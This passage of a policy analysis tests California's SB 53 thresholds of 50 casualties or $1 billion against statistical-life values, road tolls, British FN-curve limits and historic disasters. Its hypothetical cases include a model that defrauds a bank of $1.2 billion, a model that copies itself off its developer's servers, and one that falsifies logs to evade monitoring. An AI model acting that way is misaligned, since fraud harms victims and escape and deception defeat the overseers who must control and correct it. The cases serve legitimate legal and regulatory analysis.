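The reporting duty, by contrast, covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which on the natural reading happens only when more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury. The text gives little support to the argument that a smaller attack of the kind the developer had to plan for is the same risk coming about. The other grounds for reporting do not apply, since nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. The developer may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state that its model helped with a fatal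 chemical attack.

In the fourth case, a company gives a model unsupervised access to its payment systems. The model poses as a supplier, tricks a bank into making one transfer of $1.2 billion and moves the money where it can't be recovered. Money is property, and obtaining it by deception is theft by false pretence. The loss is more than $1 billion and no exclusion applies, so the theft counts.

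If the model had stolen $1.2 billion worth of shares instead, the theft would probably still count, because the owner would have lost the shares themselves, not just some of their value. SB 53 does not specify when to measure the loss. If the bank got $500 million back the next day, one could put the loss at $1.2 billion or at $700 million, and only the larger figure crosses the threshold. If the model had sent the money to the wrong account by mistake, there would be no theft, because it would not have meant to deceive anyone.

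In the last case, a model copies itself from its developer's servers to a rented computer. Engineers find the copy three days later and delete it. The model has evaded its developer's control, which satisfies the pathway requirement. But no one is hurt and nothing is damaged, so no harm counts towards either threshold. The developer's plan must still address the risk of escape if an escaped model could foreseeably do enough harm to meet a threshold.

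Because no one was hurt in the escape, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed increased risk. A model that falsified its activity logs would probably trigger a report, but one that left through an unguarded connection would not. The FRONTIER Act would remove this distinction, because it treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured.

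### How much the numbers decide

The next table shows which of the five events would count as catastrophic harm if lawmakers kept SB 53's pathways but changed its figures. All three columns use the law's current ratio of $20 million per casualty.

| Event | More than 10 people or $200 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion (current law) | More than 1,000 people or $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
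| Bus crash, 60 dead | No | No | No |
| Dosing error, 80 dead | No | No | No |
| Poison attack, 12 dead and 30 seriously injured | Yes | No | No |
| Theft of $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escape, no harm | No | No | No |

Whether the poison attack and the theft count depends on the figures. The bus crash and the dosing error would stay outside the definition even if lawmakers cut the casualty threshold to one. Five invented cases are not a representative sample, but the same reasoning applies to most ordinary accidents, because they are honest mistakes and the pathways exclude almost all of those. This matters when comparing 50 deaths with the toll of a train crash.

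The figures matter most where the pathway is easy to meet. Without them, the definition would cover every automated scam, even one in which an unsupervised model cheats one person out of $50, because that is theft by false pretence. The figures matter much less when a developer is planning for weapons. If its model could help someone start an epidemic, the possible death toll is far above 50, 100 or 1,000, so the developer has to plan for it under any of those thresholds. The hard question is whether the model's help is expert-level and goes beyond what is already public.

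## How do the figures compare with harm society already tolerates?

SB 53 and the laws that copy it set their thresholds for a single incident. Fifty casualties can look like a very low threshold for a catastrophe because American roads kill 50 people about every 12 hours, but road deaths come from thousands of separate crashes. A closer comparison is a British limit on how often one industrial site may have an accident that kills 50 people or more.

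The two American thresholds are also unequal. At the values federal agencies use for preventing deaths and injuries, 50 deaths come to less than $1 billion, and 50 serious injuries come to less than $100 million.

### Deaths, injuries and dollars on one scale

Federal agencies use the value of a statistical life to weigh lives saved against money spent. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, for example when they choose a job or buy a product, rather than the price of any particular person. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

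The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts the current value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024. At the 2025 value, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths.

For injuries, the department multiplies the same value by a fraction that rises with severity. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which the federal regulator of trucks and buses uses to price crashes, lists 0.105 for a "serious" injury, 0.266 for a "severe" one and 0.593 for a "critical" one. A serious injury, such as a crushed hand, therefore counts as about $1.5 million. A court applying SB 53 might set a different threshold for serious injury, but the scale gives a reasonable idea of the range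 of values.

| Smallest number that meets the casualty threshold | Value | Number needed to exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $724 million | 71 |
| 51 critical injuries | $429 million | 119 |
| 51 severe injuries | $193 million | 265 |
| 51 serious injuries | $76 million | 671 |

An explosion that killed 11 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the casualty threshold with harm worth about $216 million, while an incident that hurt nobody would need more than $1 billion in property damage to qualify. In dollar terms, the casualty threshold is lower than the damage threshold for every mix of deaths and injuries, and at its lowest it is about one-thirteenth as high.

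At today's value of a statistical life, the earlier threshold of 100 deaths would be worth $1.42 billion, more than the $1 billion damage threshold. The cut to 50 deaths lowered that figure to $710 million, which is below the damage threshold.

Lawmakers could defend the gap by arguing that people matter more than property, which owners can insure and rebuild. That argument fits a threshold of 50 deaths quite well, but it doesn't easily explain why 51 crushed hands count as much as 51 deaths. A more likely reason for counting them equally is convenience, since officials can count the dead and injured within days if they don't have to grade each injury.

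The comparison for deaths is less certain than the one for injuries, because economists disagree about the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set a central value of $9.1 million and required analysts to test their results with $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. A range of the same proportions around today's value would run from about $8.1 million to $20.1 million, so 50 deaths could be valued at between $406 million and just over $1 billion. At the top of that range, the two thresholds are almost equal for deaths, but 50 serious injuries would still come to only $106 million.

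Agencies also disagree about whose deaths to value more highly. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's death at twice the adult figure, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that its approach had no sound rationale. SB 53 avoids this dispute by counting every person equally.

The gap between 50 deaths and $1 billion is likely to close even if lawmakers do nothing. The damage threshold is fixed, while the value of a statistical life rises with prices and incomes, and it grew by about 3.5 percent a year between 2012 and 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach $20 million in about 2035, and 50 deaths would then be valued at $1 billion.

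### How long everyday hazards take to kill fifty people

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 100 a day or 50 every 12 hours, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts deaths in the first half of 2026 at 16,750, a slightly lower rate of 50 about every 13 hours. In California, where the 50-casualty threshold originated, 912 people died on the roads in the first three months of 2026, or 50 about every five days.

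Traffic crashes also cost society $340 billion a year, or $1 billion about every 26 hours, according to a federal study cited in Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026). Adding a value for lost quality of life raises the total to $1.37 trillion, or $1 billion about every six and a half hours. Much of the cost comes from things like medical care and lost work, which SB 53 may not count as property damage.

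Other activities take anywhere from hours to years to kill 50 people. The firearm and aviation figures in this table are rough recent averages.

| Hazard | Deaths | Time to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, United States | Roughly 45,000 a year, more than half of them suicides | About 10 hours |
| Roads, United States | 36,640 in 2025 | About 12 hours |
| Cyclists, United States | 1,148 in 2025 | About 16 days |
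| Civil aviation, United States | Roughly 300 a year, mostly in small private aircraft | About two months |
| Construction, Great Britain | 51 in 2023/24 | About a year |
| Farming, forestry and fishing, Great Britain | 23 in 2024/25 | About two years |

Fifty deaths seem few compared with the toll on American roads, but they equal a whole year's deaths on British building sites, in one of the country's more dangerous industries. The British figures come from two annual reports by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, *Work Related Fatal Injuries in Great Britain 2024* (2024) and *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025).

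Medicines and air pollution probably kill far more than 50 people a day in the United States, but nobody can count these deaths directly. A patient who dies after taking a drug may have died of the illness instead, and estimates of deaths from adverse reactions range from a few thousand a year to more than 100,000. For air pollution, researchers compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places and calculate how many people would have lived longer in clean air. Their US estimates commonly range from tens of thousands of deaths a year to more than 100,000, but they can seldom tell which individual deaths pollution caused.

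All these tolls accumulate over time, so their size depends on the period and population chosen. The same roads kill four people an hour, 100 a day or 36,640 a year. Fifty deaths can therefore look trivial compared with a year of driving, or enormous compared with a minute of it. An incident that kills 50 people has the same toll whatever the period, but one still needs to know how often such incidents happen.

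Road deaths are also predictable. The toll can shift by thousands from one year to the next, as it did in 2021, when it rose by 4,223, but tens of thousands of Americans will almost certainly die on the roads next year, and hospitals, insurers and police forces plan for it. Almost all fatal crashes kill only one or two people, so hardly any would meet SB 53's casualty threshold on their own. A technology that killed 36,640 people a year one at a time would never meet it.

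The comparison with roads shows that a society can tolerate a very large number of small accidents. To find out whether it would accept a single accident that killed 50 people, one has to look at the rules for accidents of that kind.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

Safety regulators distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person will die, from societal risk, the chance that one accident will kill many people. If a chemical plant has one house next to it and a builder puts up 200 more at the same distance, the individual risk to the first family stays the same. But the societal risk is much higher, because a gas leak could now kill hundreds of people.

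Engineers show societal risk on an FN-curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a certain number of people (N). Suppose a plant is expected to have a fire that kills 5 people once in 100 years, an explosion that kills 20 once in 1,000 years, and a gas release that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least one person is the sum of all three, 1.11 percent. The chance of one that kills at least 20 is 0.11 percent, because the fire kills only 5. The chance of one that kills at least 50 is 0.01 percent, because only the gas release kills that many.

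In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator HSE proposes a limit on this curve. It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example has a risk of one in 10,000, so it passes. It would fail if the gas release were expected once in 2,000 years. Even when a plant passes, its operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

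HSE based the limit on studies of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and on the decision that followed. Parliament discussed the danger to nearby residents, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after the operators made improvements. HSE stresses that its limits are guidelines and that this one applies directly only to major industrial installations. It warns that the limit may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to AI would require even more caution.

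The limit is still strict. An accident that killed exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years would cause an average of one death a century. If 10,000 people lived within reach of the plant, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying in such an accident, which HSE normally regards as very low. Yet HSE would treat anything more frequent as intolerable, because the deaths would come all at once.

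This gives California's casualty threshold some support, because HSE, a regulator with long experience of industrial accidents, also chose 50 deaths in one event as a size that needs its own rule. But HSE's figure is harder to reach because it excludes injuries. It is also only one point on a curve, and HSE refers readers to methods for extending the limit to other numbers of deaths.

A common rule requires accidents ten times as large to be ten times as rare, which would allow 500 deaths no more than once in 50,000 years. Dutch planners have used a steeper rule, which requires them to be a hundred times as rare. Their guideline for a hazardous site allows 50 deaths or more about once in 2.5 million years. This is 500 times stricter than the British limit, even though the two countries are neighbours with similar industries.

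SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but not its frequency. The model in the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. If that were a yearly chance and HSE's limit applied to AI, the risk would be five times too high, and the developer would have to reduce it or, in most cases, stop. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risk if it is material.

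Lawmakers would find it hard to borrow the British approach. Engineers can estimate how often a storage tank will fail from decades of records on similar tanks, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models. It is also unclear what should count as a site. If five companies each kept their yearly risk at one in 5,000, the industry's yearly risk would be about one in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists setting criteria for acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems.

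### Are fifty deaths at once worse than fifty separate deaths?

The "single incident" rule in SB 53 and HSE's limit both give special weight to deaths that happen together. Researchers have debated whether this is justified since at least the 1970s.

One way to state the disagreement is to treat the harm to society from an accident that kills N people as proportional to N<sup>α</sup>. If α is 1, 50 deaths at once are as bad as 50 separate deaths. If α is 1.5, they are as bad as about 354 separate deaths, and if α is 2, as bad as 2,500. People who think large accidents are disproportionately bad believe α is greater than 1.

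Fifty deaths in one event can do more harm than fifty separate deaths. Fifty badly burned people can overwhelm a region's hospitals, so some will die who would have survived if they had arrived one at a time. A village that loses 50 people in a night may lose most of a school class or all of its doctors, along with many of the people who would have helped the bereaved.

Some researchers have looked for α in accident statistics. Rasbash, a fire-safety researcher, concluded from records of fatal fires in homes and other buildings that there was an aversion to catastrophe. The inference is that if fires with many victims are much rarer than fires with few, society must be working harder to prevent them. But such fires may be rare because few buildings hold many people, or because several safeguards have to fail together. Their frequency is therefore weak evidence of how bad people think they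 are.

The main argument for setting α at 1 is that each victim loses the same thing however many others die. If officials spend more per life to prevent large accidents, more people may die in total. With $100 million, a government could save 20 people through road improvements that cost $5 million per life, or 5 people through chemical-plant improvements that cost $20 million per life. If it chose the plant, 15 more people would die, and it would have to explain to the crash victims' families why deaths in a single large accident matter more.

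Fairness can also conflict with avoiding large accidents. Suppose a danger is certain to kill one of two people, chosen in advance, and leave the other safe. It would seem fairer to give each an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but both people now have a 25 percent chance of dying together. Someone who wants to spread risk evenly must therefore accept a greater chance of the worst outcome. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a general version of this result in 1980.

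In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued from several empirical studies that no function of the number of deaths can adequately describe an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A train crash that kills 50 people may have little effect beyond the victims and their families if everyone understands how it happened. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody outright, but it changed the industry for decades because people took it as a sign that reactors were less safe than they had thought.

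If they are right, 50 casualties is a poor measure of how much an AI incident matters. A model that killed one person after evading its developer's control might be a more serious warning than one that contributed to 60 deaths in a way experts already understood. SB 53's reporting rules partly allow for this, but its definition of catastrophic risk still depends on the toll.

The usual reply is that regulators need something they can estimate in advance. Engineers can calculate how many people a gas cloud might kill, but not how alarmed the public will be. HSE defends FN-curves on similar grounds, conceding that the method has drawbacks but calling it a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". One can defend the casualty threshold in the same way. A developer can at least ask whether misuse of its model could hurt more than 50 people, although it may not be able to answer with much confidence.

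A better argument for the single-incident rule, and one that does not depend on α, is that people have a chance to intervene when deaths come one at a time. If a medical chatbot causes one death in January and another in February, the company can fix it, a court can hear a claim, or a regulator can order it off the market before 50 people have died. An engineered disease or an attack on a power grid might allow no such correction, so developers have to plan for such events beforehand.

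This argument depends on somebody noticing the early deaths and tracing them to the model. That is likely with a car crash, which leaves a wreck and a police report, but much less likely with a dosing error spread across 40 hospitals, where each death may look like an ordinary medical failure. In such cases, the single-incident rule could exclude deaths that the ordinary process of correction would also miss.

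### Consent, benefit and control

People judge a hazard by how many it kills, but also by whether they chose the risk, what they get in return and whether they can do anything about it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards that others impose on them. Critics pointed out that he inferred this from accident statistics, which reflect people's preferences only if they know the risks and have real alternatives.

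HSE makes a smaller allowance for choice. It sets the upper limit on the risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The average American's chance of dying on the road is about one in 9,300 a year, slightly more than the British regulator would normally allow a factory to impose on its neighbours.

Society tolerates road deaths largely because the drivers who create the danger also benefit from driving. It gets them to work, and they can lower their own risk by driving sober and slowing down. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, gave medicines as another example of benefits that come with hazards, since powerful drugs also have powerful side effects. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights,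 heating and life-support machines.

Consent does not explain all the harm that people tolerate. A cyclist killed by a speeding driver chose to ride but did not agree to the speeding. More than 1,000 American cyclists die each year, and Claims Journal reports that their deaths rose by 4 percent in 2025 while total road deaths fell. Most people also have little choice about the air they breathe. Some harm persists because it is familiar or because its victims have little political influence, so its persistence does not show that the public has endorsed it as a standard.

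Society can tolerate a harm and still regulate it. Governments license drivers, set vehicle safety standards and order recalls, and these rules are far more intrusive than SB 53's requirement to publish a plan. Someone who argues that AI should be treated like cars because cars kill 50 people every 12 hours is, if anything, arguing for more regulation of AI.

People can also demand strict rules after very few deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the English coast. The historic risk of such trips was low, and HSE notes that Britain normally reserves licensing for much more dangerous activities, such as making explosives. Respondents to a public consultation nevertheless supported licences for companies that run adventure trips for young people. Parents had handed control to these companies and expected a very high standard of care.

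The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied such attitudes by asking people to rate about 90 activities and technologies. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, reports that people considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought the risks of microwave ovens were poorly understood, but voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic. They rated nuclear power badly on almost everything, judging its risks involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic.

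The AI risks in SB 53 are closer to the involuntary risks of nuclear power than to the voluntary risks of driving. Someone who uses a model to write letters benefits from it and can stop at any time, but a commuter who breathes in a nerve agent that a model helped to make never accepted that risk and could not have reduced it. This is a good reason to hold such risks to a stricter standard than road accidents. It doesn't help much in choosing between 50 casualties and some other number, because the commuter would not have consented to an attack whether it had 12 victims or 51.

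## Which past technological disasters would cross either threshold?

Past disasters often cross one threshold by a wide margin and miss the other. The collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, killed 1,134 people, but the only property lost was the building and its contents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but ruined a reactor that had cost about $700 million, or roughly $3 billion in today's money.

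The table below applies both thresholds to sixteen disasters. It considers only the size of the harm, because the listed pathways would exclude nearly all of them. Older disasters should be judged by what the same damage would cost today, since a billion dollars bought far more in 1979 than it does now. The property figures for Texas City, Roncador, Deepwater Horizon and Mumbai High are in 2025 dollars and come from *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*, published by the insurance broker Marsh.

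| Disaster | Deaths | Serious injuries | Cost | Crosses on casualties? | Crosses on damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 within months; thousands of later cancer deaths projected | 106 survivors of acute radiation sickness | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 officially attributed to radiation; about 2,300 linked to evacuation | Few | Roughly $200 billion | Yes, if evacuation deaths count | Yes |
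| Camp Fire, California, 2018 | 85 | Few recorded | About $16.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 3,787 by the state's count; other estimates exceed 15,000 | About 3,900 severe and permanent | $470 million settlement, mostly for victims | Yes | No |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | 1,134 | Many of about 2,500 injured | One building and its contents | Yes | No |
| Lion Air 737 MAX, 2018 | 189 | None | One aircraft | Yes | No |
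| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, 2019 | 157 | None | One aircraft | Yes | No |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | 72 | Dozens treated in hospital | One tower block | Yes | No |
| Texas City refinery, 2005 | 15 | Up to 66 | $361 million in property; over $1.5 billion in all | Probably | Only on a broad count |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | 0 | Reactor worth about $3 billion today, plus clean-up | No | Yes |
| Roncador oil platform, Brazil, 2001 | 11 | None reported | $1.1 billion in property | No | Yes |
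| Baltimore bridge, 2024 | 6 | 1 | $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion to rebuild | No | Yes, at replacement cost |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | 17 | $830 million in property; tens of billions in all | No | Depends on clean-up |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | 0 | 0 | About $2.2 billion in all | No | Depends on clean-up |
| Mumbai High oil platform, 2005 | 22 | Unclear | $668 million in property | Probably not | No |
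| Colgan Air crash, 2009 | 50 | 0 | One aircraft and one house | No | No |

### Disasters that cross on casualties

Estimates of the death toll at Bhopal differ by a factor of four or more. A pesticide plant belonging to Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the city at night, and many victims died before anyone recorded their names. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, while campaigners and some researchers add thousands who died of lung disease in the following years. Even the lowest official count is more than forty times the threshold of fifty deaths.

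Chernobyl crosses the 50-death threshold less clearly than its reputation suggests. Two workers died on the night of the explosion and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months, so the immediate deaths fall short of 50. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in another 106 people, who survived, which brings the total of dead and injured to 136. The much larger figures are projections of cancer deaths. A group of United Nations agencies estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, and researchers who also counted lightly exposed populations across Europe have projected tens of thousands. Most of these victims can't be identified individually.

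At Fukushima, nearly all the deaths came from the evacuation. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. An inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament found that at least 60 hospital patients and care-home residents died within weeks as a result of the move, some after hours on buses without medical care. Prefectural officials have since linked about 2,300 deaths to the upheaval, although the earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of them. SB 53 requires only a material contribution to death, so the evacuation deaths would probably count, even though officials ordered the evacuation to save lives.

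Whether the Texas City explosion crosses the casualty threshold depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which SB 53 doesn't define. Workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which spouted from a stack and exploded beside temporary trailers. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, counted 15 deaths and 180 injuries, while Marsh lists only 105 injuries. The investigators classed 66 of the injured as serious, which would make 81 casualties, but they included anyone who needed medical treatment or restricted duties. Some of the 66 had burns and broken bones, and others may have had little more than a sprain. The explosion crosses the threshold if at least 36 of them count as seriously injured under SB 53.

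The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a common cause, but each crosses the fifty-death threshold by itself. In both, flight-control software known as MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft were worth perhaps $100 million each. The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion in total, but hardly any of that was property damage. The cost was mainly due to regulators grounding the model for 20 months and airlines wanting compensation.

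### Disasters that cross on money, with few or no deaths

Large industrial sites can lose a billion dollars' worth of equipment with almost nobody present. In 2009 a ship hit an unmanned platform in Norway's Ekofisk oil field and caused damage that Marsh values at $1.1 billion in 2025 dollars. Marsh lists only seven oil, gas and petrochemical accidents since 1974 with losses above $1 billion, about one every seven years. The largest was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which cost $2.5 billion in 2025 dollars. It killed 165 of the 226 people aboard and was the only one of the seven to kill more than 50.

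The container ship *Dali* lost power and struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* records six dead road workers, one seriously injured survivor and more than $18 million of damage to the ship. The agency had no replacement cost for the bridge when it reported.

Whether the collapse crosses the damage threshold depends on how that bridge is valued. The state's insurance policy paid $350 million. ENR's *MDTA Says Key Bridge Rebuild Could Cost $5.2B* gives the first estimate for a new bridge as $1.7 billion and attributes the later increase to more expensive materials and a stronger design. ABC News (2025) reports a current range of $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. SB 53 doesn't specify how to value lost property. A court would probably be reluctant to count the cost of the extra strength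 as damage, because Maryland never owned a bridge that strong. But Maryland can't buy a fifty-year-old replacement, so the $1.7 billion estimate for a more ordinary new bridge seems a better measure than the insurance payment, and it exceeds the threshold.

### Whether clean-up, fines and lost business count

Roncador and Deepwater Horizon each killed 11 people and sank a floating oil installation. Marsh puts the damage to the installations and their equipment, in 2025 dollars, at $1.1 billion for Roncador and $830 million for Deepwater Horizon. Counting only that damage, Roncador crosses the billion-dollar threshold and Deepwater Horizon does not, even though few people outside Brazil have heard of Roncador and Deepwater Horizon released about five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

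The ranking reverses once the cost of the oil spill is included. An earlier edition of Marsh's list, *100 Largest Losses*, puts the total cost of Deepwater Horizon at tens of billions of dollars. Some of this is clearly not property damage, such as BP's $5.5 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act, or the bookings lost by a hotel whose beach stayed clean.

BP spent more than $14 billion on the clean-up, which is harder to classify. Oil on a beach damages somebody's property, often a state's or county's, and courts commonly measure damage by the cost of repairing it. On that view, a small part of the clean-up would cover the $170 million that Deepwater Horizon still needs to reach $1 billion. A strict reader could object that much of the money went on skimming oil from the open sea, which nobody owns. Even so, a court would be unlikely to leave the accident below the threshold.

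East Palestine is closer to the billion-dollar threshold. A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in the Ohio town after a wheel bearing overheated, and officials later burned off the vinyl chloride in five tank cars. The railway had recorded more than $1.6 billion in charges by the time federal investigators reported in mid-2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues in Norfolk Southern’s Ohio derailment*. Value the Markets' *Norfolk Southern CEO optimistic about 2025 after solid fourth quarter* reports that by early 2025 the company expected a total of nearly $2.2 billion, about half of it for legal costs and settlements.

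Without the legal half, about $1.1 billion of the cost remains, most of it for removing and treating contaminated soil and water. If all of the cleanup counts, the derailment exceeds the $1 billion threshold by about a tenth. If none of it does, the loss is 38 derailed cars, their cargo and a stretch of track, together worth far less than $1 billion. The settlements complicate the count further, because some of the money compensated residents for damage to their homes and some paid for illness, disruption or lawyers.

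A developer assessing a future risk would face the same uncertainty, with no accounts to consult. It would have to decide whether to count clean-up and lost business before it could tell whether a foreseeable accident would reach $1 billion. The choice matters most for events such as the worldwide software outage of 2024, where lost business made up much of the cost.

### Disasters that cross neither

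In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one man in the house. The total of 50 deaths is one short of the casualty threshold. Congress responded with a law that led to much stricter training and experience requirements for airline pilots, and many in the industry still regard the crash as a turning point.

The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia crosses neither threshold. It killed 29 men and was the worst American coal-mining accident in forty years. The Mumbai High accident probably crosses neither threshold as well. A support vessel carrying an injured worker hit one of the oil platform's pipes, and the fire that followed killed 22 people and destroyed the platform, worth $668 million in 2025 dollars. The accident could cross a threshold only if at least 29 survivors were seriously hurt.

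East Palestine also belongs in this group if clean-up costs are excluded. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the federal safety board, objected to people who played down the derailment because nobody had died. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* quotes her reply that "the absence of a fatality or injury doesn’t mean the presence of safety".

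People call an event a disaster for several reasons, including sudden deaths, the loss to a small community, and the suspicion that somebody could have prevented it. None of these depends on reaching 51 casualties, so the public doesn't start using the word at that number. That doesn't make the threshold wrong, since a legal definition need not match everyday speech.

### Slow harms with no single incident

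Between the early 2000s and 2014, General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund the company set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

The 124 deaths alone are more than twice the casualty threshold, but they came in separate crashes over about a decade, usually one or two at a time. A lawyer could argue that the company's decision to approve the switch was the single incident, but that strains the word more than applying it to a faulty software update that kills people within three weeks. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have suited the case better because it also covered a course of conduct, and the deaths would have met even its higher threshold of 100.

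The painkiller Vioxx did far more harm. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed such claims and later paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault.

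Even the lower estimate is about 1,700 times the casualty threshold. Yet doctors did not see a disaster in their own hospitals, because heart attacks are common and they could not tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the drug. Researchers found the harm only by comparing large groups of people.

### How often accidents kill more than fifty people

The best-known international record of disasters is EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. It includes accidents that kill at least 10 people or affect at least 100. *Technological Disasters* (2022), a newsletter from CRED, the research centre that runs the database, reports 5,390 technological disasters between 2000 and 2021, with 166,068 deaths. That is about 245 disasters a year, with an average of 31 deaths each.

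The newsletter does not give the number of disasters that killed more than 50 people, but one can estimate it. The recorded deaths allow for at most about 148 such disasters a year, and the true figure must be far lower because most disasters are much smaller. Accident tolls often roughly follow a pattern in which the number of accidents with at least a given toll falls by the same proportion each time that toll doubles. If the number falls by about 60 percent with each doubling, from 10 deaths up to the 2,000 or so in the deadliest event, the average toll is about 31, as in the database. On this pattern, about one disaster in ten kills more than 50 people, or roughly 25 a year.

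A reasonable range is perhaps 15 to 40 a year, since real accidents may not follow the pattern exactly. CRED also found that the number of disasters fell by about 12 each year over the period, a trend that would leave only about a dozen with more than 50 deaths in 2021. Transport accidents make up 69 percent of entries, and the deadliest often involve overloaded ferries and migrant boats. The database also counts crowd crushes as technological, which stretches the term.

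In the United States, accidents on this scale are rare enough to list. Seven killed more than 50 people between 2000 and 2025:

- the Alaska Airlines crash off California in 2000 (88 deaths)
- the American Airlines crash in New York in 2001 (265)
- the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003 (100)
- the Camp Fire in 2018 (85)
- the collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, in 2021 (98)
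- the Lahaina fire in Hawaii in 2023 (102)
- the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in 2025 (67)

The seven disasters on the list average about one every four years. The list includes the two wildfires because power lines started them, and leaves out deliberate attacks and disasters in which a storm or extreme cold caused most of the harm. Counting the deaths of 53 migrants in an overheated lorry in San Antonio in 2022 would add an eighth entry.

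These counts cover deaths only. Including accidents like Texas City, which had few deaths and many serious injuries, would raise both totals, but nobody seems to have counted such accidents by the standard in SB 53. The database is even less useful for the damage threshold, because only about 1 percent of its entries record an economic loss.

### Almost none would meet a listed pathway

No frontier model played a part in any of these disasters. If one had taken the place of the people or software involved, in nearly every case the harm still would not count, because the causes were mistakes and neglect. Investigators traced the Baltimore collision to a label that kept a signal wire from fitting properly into its terminal. At Texas City, faulty instruments failed to warn tired operators that the tower was overfull. The power company behind the Camp Fire pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary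 manslaughter, which is not one of SB 53's four crimes.

The 737 MAX crashes come closer, because the aircraft had in a loose sense escaped its users' control. The pilots pulled the nose up and the flight software, MCAS, kept pushing it down. But MCAS was responding to its sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to, and it was a narrow program with no general abilities. The same error by a frontier model would probably count as a malfunction, not as evasion.

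Bhopal is the one disaster whose cause could change whether it counts. The gas was as deadly as a chemical weapon, but the plant used it to make pesticide, so the weapons pathway would not apply. Most accounts blame poor maintenance and safety systems that were out of service. Union Carbide maintained that a disgruntled worker had deliberately put water into the tank to spoil the batch. If a model running the plant had done that against its operators' instructions, it would have evaded their control, and all the deaths would count toward the threshold.

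## Would the 2024 CrowdStrike outage have counted?

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage probably cost more than $5 billion, but it would not have counted under SB 53, because no frontier model played a part in it and the cause was an honest mistake. It also may not have crossed the damage threshold, since most of the cost was lost revenue and extra expenses rather than damaged property.

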